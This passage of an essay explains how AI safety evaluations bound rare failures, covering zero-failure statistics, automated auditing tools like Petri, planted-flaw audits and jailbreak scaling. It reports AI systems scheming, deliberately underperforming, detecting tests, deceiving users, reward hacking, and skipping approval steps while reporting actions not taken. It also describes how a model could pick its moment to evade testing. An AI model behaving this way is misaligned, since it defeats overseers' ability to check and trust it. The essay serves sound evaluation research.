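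Engineers make Area 3 smaller by finding unsafe scenarios, but they can't tell from this how much is left. A month without new discoveries could mean that few remain or that everyone is looking in the wrong place. AISI's researchers had no measure of what remained after their test of GPT-6 Astra and could say only that they had very probably missed some forms of misbehaviour. How often the system will run into Area 3 matters more than how many scenarios it contains, and is easier to estimate. A thousand unknown hazards that each occur once in a trillion trips are less of a problem than one that occurs once in a thousand trips.

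### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that fits a perfect record reasonably well, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

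This is where the 1.5% limit for 200 clean runs of the finance test came from. If the true failure rate were above 1.5%, the evaluator would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1.5%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need to log n = 275 million miles without a death, the distance at which 3/n equals 1.09 per 100 million. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from their study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

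Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles when the study appeared. Even if there had been no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would have been about 230 per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate. Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions.

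The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, though roads vary and developers keep changing the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, a researcher who later reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues concedes that such assumptions are normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because if the evidence wouldn't support a claim even under ideal conditions, the claim must be overoptimistic. His group's version also takes into account any good reasons developers had to trust the car before it was driven.

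### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets much higher targets. For some equipment, the chance of a catastrophic failure must be below one in a billion per hour of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) calculates how much testing it would take to demonstrate a similar level of reliability. It uses a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about ten billion hours. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

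Software engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first few bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these figures and found that the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last bugs cause failures least often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

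Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a similar result in terms of what a tester is entitled to believe. If she has no prior opinion about the failure rate and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing. A tester who already has good reasons to trust the system can start from a stronger belief, but then the testing contributes very little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester has a thousand hours to show that the system has an even chance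 of running for a million hours without failing. She would essentially have to believe this before she started testing.

She might get that belief from the developer's record. If a method of building software had met its target in all ten earlier projects, the rule of succession that Wolpert applied to species would give it an 11 in 12 chance of doing so again. The remaining 8% risk of missing the target is far too high for an airliner. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which is a strong assumption for an AI model whose developer has just changed how it is trained.

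Both papers are over thirty years old, and computers have become much faster since. Butler and Finelli had already made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If such a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing time would fall to about 16 months. An AI agent that meets an awkward invoice once a day is closer to this case than to an autopilot, although simulating a finance department takes longer than a tenth of a second.

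Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap simulation has made very long tests feasible, but add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also object to readers who attribute to them a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

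These doubts can matter more than the test's result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety analysis puts the failure rate at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is wrong and the true rate is one in 10,000. The overall risk is about 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times the rate in the analysis. In his 2025 slides, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini writes that expensive analyses of very unlikely accidents "are so often wrong".

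An assistant that pays bills doesn't need to meet aviation's safety standard. But people send the most popular models billions of queries a day, so a failure rate of one in a billion per query would still mean at least one failure a day.

### Counting the failures seen only once

The 3/n limit applies when every test has passed. Once some tests have failed, evaluators also want to know how many kinds of failure they haven't seen. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

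Assume that each test shows at most one kind of failure, and that it shows kind i with probability pᵢ. The chance that kind i is absent from the first n tests and then turns up in the next one is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the chance that the next test will show something new:

M = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The evaluators can't calculate M directly, because they know neither the probabilities nor the number of kinds. But they can count the kinds that have turned up exactly once. Call this number N₁. Kind i turns up exactly once in n tests with probability n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of N₁/n is

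Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is the same as M except for one factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is almost exactly 1 for rare failures. The chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure is therefore about N₁/n.

Suppose evaluators run 10,000 scenarios and the model fails in 120 of them. They sort the failures into 30 kinds, 14 of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that another scenario will produce a new kind of failure is 14/10,000, or 0.14%, which is about one in 700. If the model then handled a million similar real tasks, about 1,400 would go wrong in ways the evaluators had not seen in testing. At the overall failure rate of 1.2%, the model would fail about 12,000 times, so these would be more than a tenth of all failures.

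The evaluators can learn a lot this way about failures nobody has seen, but the estimate has weaknesses. Chance could easily have produced 10 or 18 single sightings instead of 14. The estimate also depends on how the evaluators sort the failures. If they count splitting a bill and asking the supplier to split it as one kind of failure, some of the single sightings disappear and the estimate falls, even though the model hasn't changed. If they find no failures, N₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which implies far more certainty than the tests justify. They should then use 3/n, which gives 0.03% for 10,000 scenarios.

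The estimate also leaves out failures that the judge doesn't recognise, such as the six small payments that look ordinary in the log. Finally, the 0.14% is a frequency and doesn't measure severity. The failures it covers might all be clumsy emails, or one might be an irreversible act.

### Forecasting from near misses

Evaluators can learn more from each test if they measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces a dangerous answer. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so even a query that it nearly always refuses may have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of producing such an answer. An evaluator who tried that query once would almost certainly see a refusal and not discover the risk.

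Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimate this probability p for every query in a test set. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word of a particular harmful answer. Otherwise they sample the model's reply many times. They convert p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and look only at the ten highest-scoring queries. Statistical theory suggests that, at the extreme end of many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. Since one query in n lies above the score that marks the top 1/n, they fit

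log(1/n) = aψ + b

to the ten queries and extend the line to the much larger n expected in use.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in ψ means that it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a chance of about one in 460. The worst in 100,000 would have a chance of about one in 60, far higher than that of any of the thousand test queries.

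The researchers tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 queries, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer. Across a wider range of settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

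Jones and colleagues also forecast what a model would do on its own initiative. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the sample made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of its highest probability in the larger set were off by 0.14 on average. They note that a model's choice between two written options may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

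This is the best available answer to the complaint that we can't learn anything about billions of uses from a few thousand tests, but it only works for a behaviour defined in advance. Jones and colleagues could measure how close the model came to explaining how to make chlorine gas because they knew what that answer looked like, but they couldn't have done the same for a strategy they hadn't conceived of. Other researchers use a model's internal workings to estimate the probability of rare outputs, but they also have to specify the output first.

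### A system that picks its moment

All three methods assume that the inputs in testing and in real use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes between testing and use to later work. Littlewood and Strigini also write that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in use.

Suppose that a model breaks the payment rule only when it sees a particular opening, such as an approval system that has gone offline, and that it then does so with probability r. The opening is present in a share s of the test scenarios and a share u of real situations. The failure rate is sr in the tests and ur in use. If the model passes n tests, the evaluators can limit sr to 3/n, which means that the limit on the failure rate in use is

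(u/s) × (3/n).

If the opening is equally common in the tests and in real situations, the limit is 3/n as before, or 0.03% for 10,000 clean tests. If it is present in 1% of real situations but only 0.1% of the tests, the limit rises tenfold, to 0.3%. If the tests never include it, they place no limit on r. A model that passed all 10,000 tests could still break the rule every time the approval system went offline, which would be in 1% of real situations.

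Engineers can often correct for the difference when it comes from ordinary changes in conditions. A carmaker that tested in Arizona and wants to sell in Norway can look up how often it snows there and test more in snow. Evaluators can make the same kind of correction for a system that chooses when to act only if they know what it would recognise as an advantage, and they may not. The system may also create its own openings, for instance by persuading a colleague to switch off the approval system, in which case u depends on the system itself.

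None of this requires the model to know it is in a test. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse, because a model that can tell tests from real use could treat real use as the opening, and then s is zero by definition.

Strategic systems can also violate the assumption that trials are independent. The agents in ExploitGym shared a message board, so 1,200 of them provided far fewer than 1,200 independent trials.

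Evaluators can restore the match between tests and use by sampling from real use. If a company thoroughly checks a random 1% of real payments, and the model can't tell in advance which ones, then a clean sample of n payments limits the failure rate among all payments so far to about 3/n. Jones and colleagues make a similar proposal, to run their forecasts continuously on a deployed model, which they expect to be less affected by changes in the queries. Companies should do this for ordinary misconduct. It offers much less protection against a single disastrous act, because a 1% sample would miss that act 99 times in 100, and even if a reviewer found it, it would be too late to prevent the harm.

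### Eleven tests, about three abilities

A system can't choose when to do something it is unable to do. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case that relied on this. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and how people are using and overseeing it) and stealth at the level of the best humans. DeepMind tested the model for both and concluded that it didn't have enough of either.

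Six outside specialists in safety and AI spent about four person-months examining this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that the eleven situational-awareness tests were in effect only about three distinct tests. Nine measured the same ability, noticing that a task is impossible without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

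This matters for every calculation that divides by n. Eleven failures at eleven unrelated tasks would be fairly good evidence that a model lacks a general ability, but nine failures at one task may have a single cause that has nothing to do with situational awareness, such as giving up too soon. The reviewers note that each test also took place in a single session, so the tests couldn't detect awareness that builds up as a model accumulates memories.

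The five stealth tests also varied in how well they supported DeepMind's claim. The reviewers thought two of them gave it real support, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and another in which it had to get prohibited text past a monitor. They counted two others as weak evidence against it. In one of these, a test of sabotaging decisions, models swayed people's choices 35–56% of the time without being caught. Overall, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities on these tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use.

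They also questioned whether severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least a hundred deaths, or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike is a strong example because the damage in Britain alone was estimated at $2 billion or more. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was below the reviewers' threshold.

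Barrett and colleagues add that safety-critical industries typically require failure rates of about one in a billion for systems that could do severe harm, and that no known method can show this from outside behaviour alone. The second point applies Littlewood and Strigini's result to AI. The standard is demanding for a safety case that may have been meant as research, and the reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind, and they praise DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests.

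DeepMind explained its main claim to the reviewers before they began and was able to comment on a draft. Its original paper had already conceded several of their points, acknowledging that the tests might be too hard or too specific, that its human comparison scores were few and noisy, and that a model might deliberately underperform. DeepMind still expected its conclusion to hold for the near future, meaning immediate successors released within four months. The reviewers object that it did not estimate the remaining risk or take steps to rule out deliberate underperformance. A model with the awareness that DeepMind was testing for would have been able to hide it and would have had a reason to do so.

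## Test scenarios written by AI systems

Evaluators who build every test by hand can make only a few, and they are tempted to reuse a setting that works, as DeepMind did with its configuration file. An AI system can write far more scenarios than a person can, and more varied ones.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) introduced the idea of using one model to write inputs meant to draw harmful answers out of another. In today's tools, an auditor model invents a workplace, plays the people in it and adapts to what the target model does. This makes testing much cheaper, but it narrows the coverage gap only if the auditor finds dangers that nobody thought to specify.

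### From a paragraph to a simulated office

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes Petri, a leading tool of this kind that anyone can use for free. To run the finance test with it, an evaluator would first write a seed instruction, a paragraph of plain English like a briefing for a colleague. In it, she would tell the auditor to play a manager about to board a plane, give the target an email account and a payment tool with a 10,000-dollar limit, and find out whether the target gets round the limit. One of Anthropic's own seeds is set in a hospital. The target learns from a memo that administrators will shut down any AI system that favours expensive treatments, and has access to a settings file that would let it switch off their monitoring.

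The auditor then plans the scene, writes the target's background instructions and makes up the tools. No payment software exists, so when the target tries to pay a bill, the auditor writes the reply that such software would give. When the target emails the manager's deputy, the auditor answers as the deputy. This improves on a hand-built simulation, whose characters can only follow their script. If the target asks the supplier to cancel the invoice and send two smaller ones, the auditor can answer as the supplier, even though the evaluator never thought of that request. But the hidden fault in the bank's software won't appear, because the auditor has no information about it either.

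If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try another. It can also write the first few words of the target's reply and let the target continue. Early versions of the auditor used these powers badly, repeating requests that the target had already refused or asking leading questions. In scenes meant to show whether a target would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know, so the scene instead tested whether the target would follow a hint.

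A judge model scores each finished conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user or trying to preserve itself. One scale covers misaligned behaviour of any kind. The judge must pick out quotations before writing its summary, because it invented fewer details in that order. The evaluator then reads the conversations with the most worrying scores and rewrites her seeds.

An evaluator still needs to read the answers herself, because AI judges make mistakes that a reader would catch. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a paper of 13 November 2026 that a judge may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if it also includes the harmful information. The paper also recommends having an AI system play the user over many turns and failing the target if any one of its answers is unacceptable. In its example, a user gradually presents a romance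 scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative, and no single question looks harmful.

### What the audits found

For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored about equally well on most scales, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning. These comparisons are more useful than the scores, because an average over 111 seeds depends on how many of them gave the target a chance to misbehave.

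Some targets reported their fictional employers to outsiders. To find out why, the researchers varied the scenarios, including some in which the company was doing nothing wrong. In one, the company was pouring clean water into the sea, and its documents said this was safe but should stay "under wraps". Some models still tried to expose it. Anthropic suggests that they were partly playing a role in what looked like a story. If so, they may not behave the same way in a duller, more realistic office.

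Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181, including some in which several AI agents might collude. It also added a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. In version 3, Anthropic separated the auditor from the target so that users can modify either one, and offered an add-on called Dish, which runs the target with the instructions and software it would have in real use. Version 3 also incorporates Bloom, an Anthropic tool that tests one chosen behaviour in depth, whereas Petri tests many in less detail. Anthropic also handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer.

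### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can't measure what share of an ordinary model's flaws an auditor finds, because they don't know how many flaws the model has. Instead, they train a flaw into a model and test whether an auditor that hasn't been told what the flaw is can find it.

In 2025, Anthropic used three kinds of AI agent to test models. One, an investigator, examined a model with a hidden goal. Three out of four human teams had identified that goal in an earlier exercise. A single investigator found it only 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers combined the findings of many investigators, the rate rose to 42%. Another agent built tests for behaviours that a researcher had named, and in 88% of its runs the test could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it.

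The agent most relevant to the coverage gap held hundreds of conversations in parallel without being told what to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read many suspicious conversations to pick them out. The ten were not a random sample of possible flaws, and even if they had been, finding seven would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

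Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on invented documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. One used only example answers that did not admit the behaviour, and the other also penalised confessions. Combining these options produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

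The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might have done better.

| What the investigator could use | Share of runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and one unusual prompting method | 34.5–35.0% |
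| Starting the target's replies for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The unusual prompting methods take the target out of its role as a helpful assistant. For example, one target had a planted behaviour of giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the investigator had the target write a user's message instead of a reply, the target kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue it needed. But investigators rarely used these methods well on their own. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, they never tried it. The large gains came when a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results. Tools that read a model's internal workings also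 helped on some targets, but less than the best prompting methods.

Success depended more on how the researchers had hidden the flaw than on which tool the investigators used. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained only on documents and discreet answers, but in 22.2% on models trained on example conversations and penalised for confessing. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of these models is most like a future model with a flaw of its own, so the 58% shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

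Investigators could also miss a flaw after seeing the evidence for it. One model became more and more excitable as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but investigators took it for flattery. This is a mild case of a more general difficulty, because researchers had thought of all 14 behaviours and could describe each in a sentence. The experiments show how well an auditor finds a flaw that it hasn't been told about but would recognise from a description. They don't test whether it can find strategies that it wouldn't recognise.

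### Who supplies the idea?

When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it said that people still had to supply the hypotheses. Models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at turning one seed into many variants. Models have become much more capable since, but in a test that Anthropic introduced in August 2026, a model's judgements of AI safety research proposals matched those of experienced researchers only 60% of the time, according to Business Standard.

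An experiment from October 2026 suggests that auditors still depend heavily on other people's ideas. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., 2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which here meant cheating on a programming task that couldn't be done honestly, and varied what the auditor could read beforehand. When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, the average score for reward hacking was 4.8 out of 10. It fell to 1.3 when the auditor could consult a real software project, and rose to 9.1 when it could read records of the target taking an existing test for the same behaviour.

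When Slater and colleagues removed the records and left only the paragraph that summarised the existing test, most of the increase remained. A person's description of how to provoke the behaviour had apparently helped the auditor more than information about the target's weaknesses. The increase disappeared under a different description of reward hacking, and neither the records nor the paragraph had a consistent effect on flattery or compliance with harmful requests. Each average rests on only about 20 conversations. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the average of 1.3 would have thought far better of the target than one who saw only the 9.1.

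AuditBench provides similar evidence that Petri's seeds, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage, directed investigators towards some flaws and away from others. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those with only chat. Half of them used those questions to ask about concerns taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the chat-only investigators almost never raised. Those with the summaries found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found a model's hidden concern for animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

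#### A list cannot show what is missing from it

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that each standard safety benchmark starts from a fixed list of harms, and that searching the list, however thoroughly, cannot reveal that a harm is missing from it. Automated attackers search the list more thoroughly than people can, and they beat human attackers on these benchmarks. Some people conclude that human testers are becoming unnecessary, but the benchmark results don't show whether the list is complete.

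Gaikwad compares this with the history of cryptography, where academics spent years judging systems by their mathematics. When Ross Anderson studied cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost all of it came from faulty installation, poor procedures and similar mistakes. People who knew about hardware and organisations had to point this out, because better mathematical attacks would not have revealed it.

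To test the argument, Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) in the other languages. By the 3/n rule, the true English rate could be as high as 4%, but the difference is too large to be chance. An obvious weakness, which Gaikwad acknowledges, is that another AI model marked the answers and no native speaker checked its marking.

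The result supports a narrower claim than the one Gaikwad argues for. The harms were the same in every language, so the list lacked only the instruction to try Yoruba, which an automated attacker could have followed as soon as anyone gave it. Gaikwad's main claim is that such an attacker would not think to try Yoruba on its own, and the experiment didn't test that. Gaikwad says the claim would be refuted if an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as local testers do.

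Gaikwad's remedy is to recruit testers from outside the developers' circle. This should work well for dangers that somebody knows about, such as a fraud that is common in Lagos but unheard of in San Francisco. It would not work for a strategy that nobody has thought of, because no outsider would know to test for it.

#### Concerns that nobody asked for

An auditor without a fixed list can partly escape Gaikwad's argument. The clearest example is the agent that Anthropic used to look for unspecified problems in Claude Opus 4. Among other things, it found what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor, the model's tendency to drift into spiritual themes in long conversations. The finding was surprising, but the behavior was harmless and visible to anyone who read the conversations.

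New concerns can also come from details that an auditor adds to a scene. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had auditors make their scenes more realistic, and the background instructions they wrote came to include steps that needed approval. Claude Opus 4.8 skipped some of these steps and reported actions it hadn't performed. In adding realism, the auditors had also created rules for the target to break. A richer scene contains more opportunities for misconduct than its author had in mind, which is probably the best reason to expect something new from AI-written scenarios. Someone still has to notice the misconduct, which was possible here because skipping approval is a familiar kind.

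Evaluators can use Good's count of failures seen only once to estimate whether a generator's scenarios are still exposing new failures. The estimate applies only to further scenarios from the same generator. If it falls close to zero, the generator may have stopped producing new kinds of scenarios while the target still has plenty of ways to fail.

### When the target suspects a test

Models are getting better at noticing that a scenario is artificial. In December 2026, OpenAI said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which gives no figures. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports the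 same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Models may not always behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. In the finance test, a model that thought the evaluator was measuring speed might split the invoice to meet the five o'clock deadline, even though it would have waited in a real office.

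A small experiment on a newer model points the other way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it, while the older Fable 5.1 cheated in 53% and 57%. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the added line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one kind of task.

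#### Making the scenes more believable

Petri's first version gave the target many clues that it was being tested. Its simulated users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people do and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. Some messages contained dates from 2024, although the target's training data included later material.

The filter and rewritten seeds in Petri 2.0 reduced the rate at which Claude models voiced a suspicion of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic had no firm evidence about suspicions that models do not voice. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, reports that researchers who examined the inner workings of Claude Mythos found it recognising tests without mentioning this in its reasoning. The added realism also made some results uninformative. When the auditor hid the temptation among routine material, some targets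 never noticed it, so their good behaviour did not show whether they would resist it.

To detect suspicions that the target did not voice, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed a copy of it two conversations, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the copy would choose the audit half the time. They then tried critique refinement, in which the auditor drafts several versions of each message, a copy of the target criticises them, and the most realistic version is used in the scenario.

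| Target | Audits that won, standard Petri | Audits that won, with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Even with this improvement, GPT-5.5 still picked out the audit 94% of the time. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a model that can spot a test when asked to compare two conversations may not consider during ordinary work whether it is being tested. Some audits were also easy to spot because their subjects were so dramatic. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had the auditor recreate ordinary programming sessions, starting each with the first message of a real one. Even then, the win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20% with either critique refinement or Dish. In their main programming tests, Dish made scenes more realistic but did not reduce the suspicions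 that models voiced.

Refinement also pulled the auditor away from the evaluator's instructions, most of all with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms mentioned the purpose of the scene only about 9% of the time. It gives the target some control over its own test as well, since a model trying to pass could advise the auditor to remove the temptations it would be likely to give in to. The researchers saw no sign of this and expect they could detect it in current models.

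Better writing can't remove every clue that a scenario is a test, because sometimes the opportunity to misbehave is itself a clue. Petri 2.0's filter deliberately leaves such clues in place, since a scenario about misusing unusual authority has to give the target that authority. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 of a model's conversations is a test, and that a chance to disable the model's monitoring appears in half of all tests but only one in 100,000 real conversations. A model that knew these figures and came across such a chance could be 98% sure it was in a test, even if every email and file were perfectly realistic.

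## Whether a test writer can be weaker than the system it tests

An evaluator can use a more capable AI model to audit an ordinary one, but no such auditor exists for the most capable model. Its developer has to use older models, copies of the new model, people, or some combination of these. A copy is only as capable as the original, and older models and people are weaker wherever the new model has overtaken them.

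### Six hundred pairs of attackers and targets

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much less successful a tester is when it is weaker than its target. They studied jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. They retrained 22 models to agree to act as attackers and set them against 29 targets, for a total of more than 600 pairs. Each attacker used automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. It had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests and needed only one success per request.

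As a measure of general capability, they took the share p of questions that a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and defined the capability gap δ as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For most targets, the attacker's success rate followed an S-shaped curve,

S = σ(kδ + b),

where σ is the same function as in the propensity formula. The median curve had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. To forecast how human testers would do, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The median curve then gives these success rates:

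| Target's score | Gap δ | Predicted success of a human tester |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

No people took part, so the forecast depends on whether a person would do as well as a model with the same score. That is doubtful, because people remember a trick that worked on one request and try it on the next, whereas the automated methods started over each time. An attacker's success also correlated more strongly with its results in social science than in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasion matters more than general knowledge. Among the targets, four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. But a curve fitted to one family of open models also predicted the results for newer OpenAI and Google models well, so the trend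 is not limited to one developer.

The study measures how well a jailbreaker can get a resisting model to do something she has already chosen, not how well she can discover the model's own strategies. More frequent refusals from a stronger target are partly good news. In the finance test, a jailbreaker would try to talk the model into splitting the invoice. If she failed, she would still not know what the model would do by itself at 4:55 with the manager on a plane. To find out, she would have to build a situation that offers the model an option she may not have thought of, and the curve does not estimate how often she would succeed.

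### Weak testers with special training

Panfilov and colleagues warned that training might turn a weak model into a much better attacker than its test score implies. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) supports this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The researchers used a small open model with four billion parameters. When they trained it directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. After training on easier targets first, it succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which was not used in its training.

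An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have recorded a success rate of zero and might have concluded that both targets were secure, even though the tester had failed because of how she prepared it.

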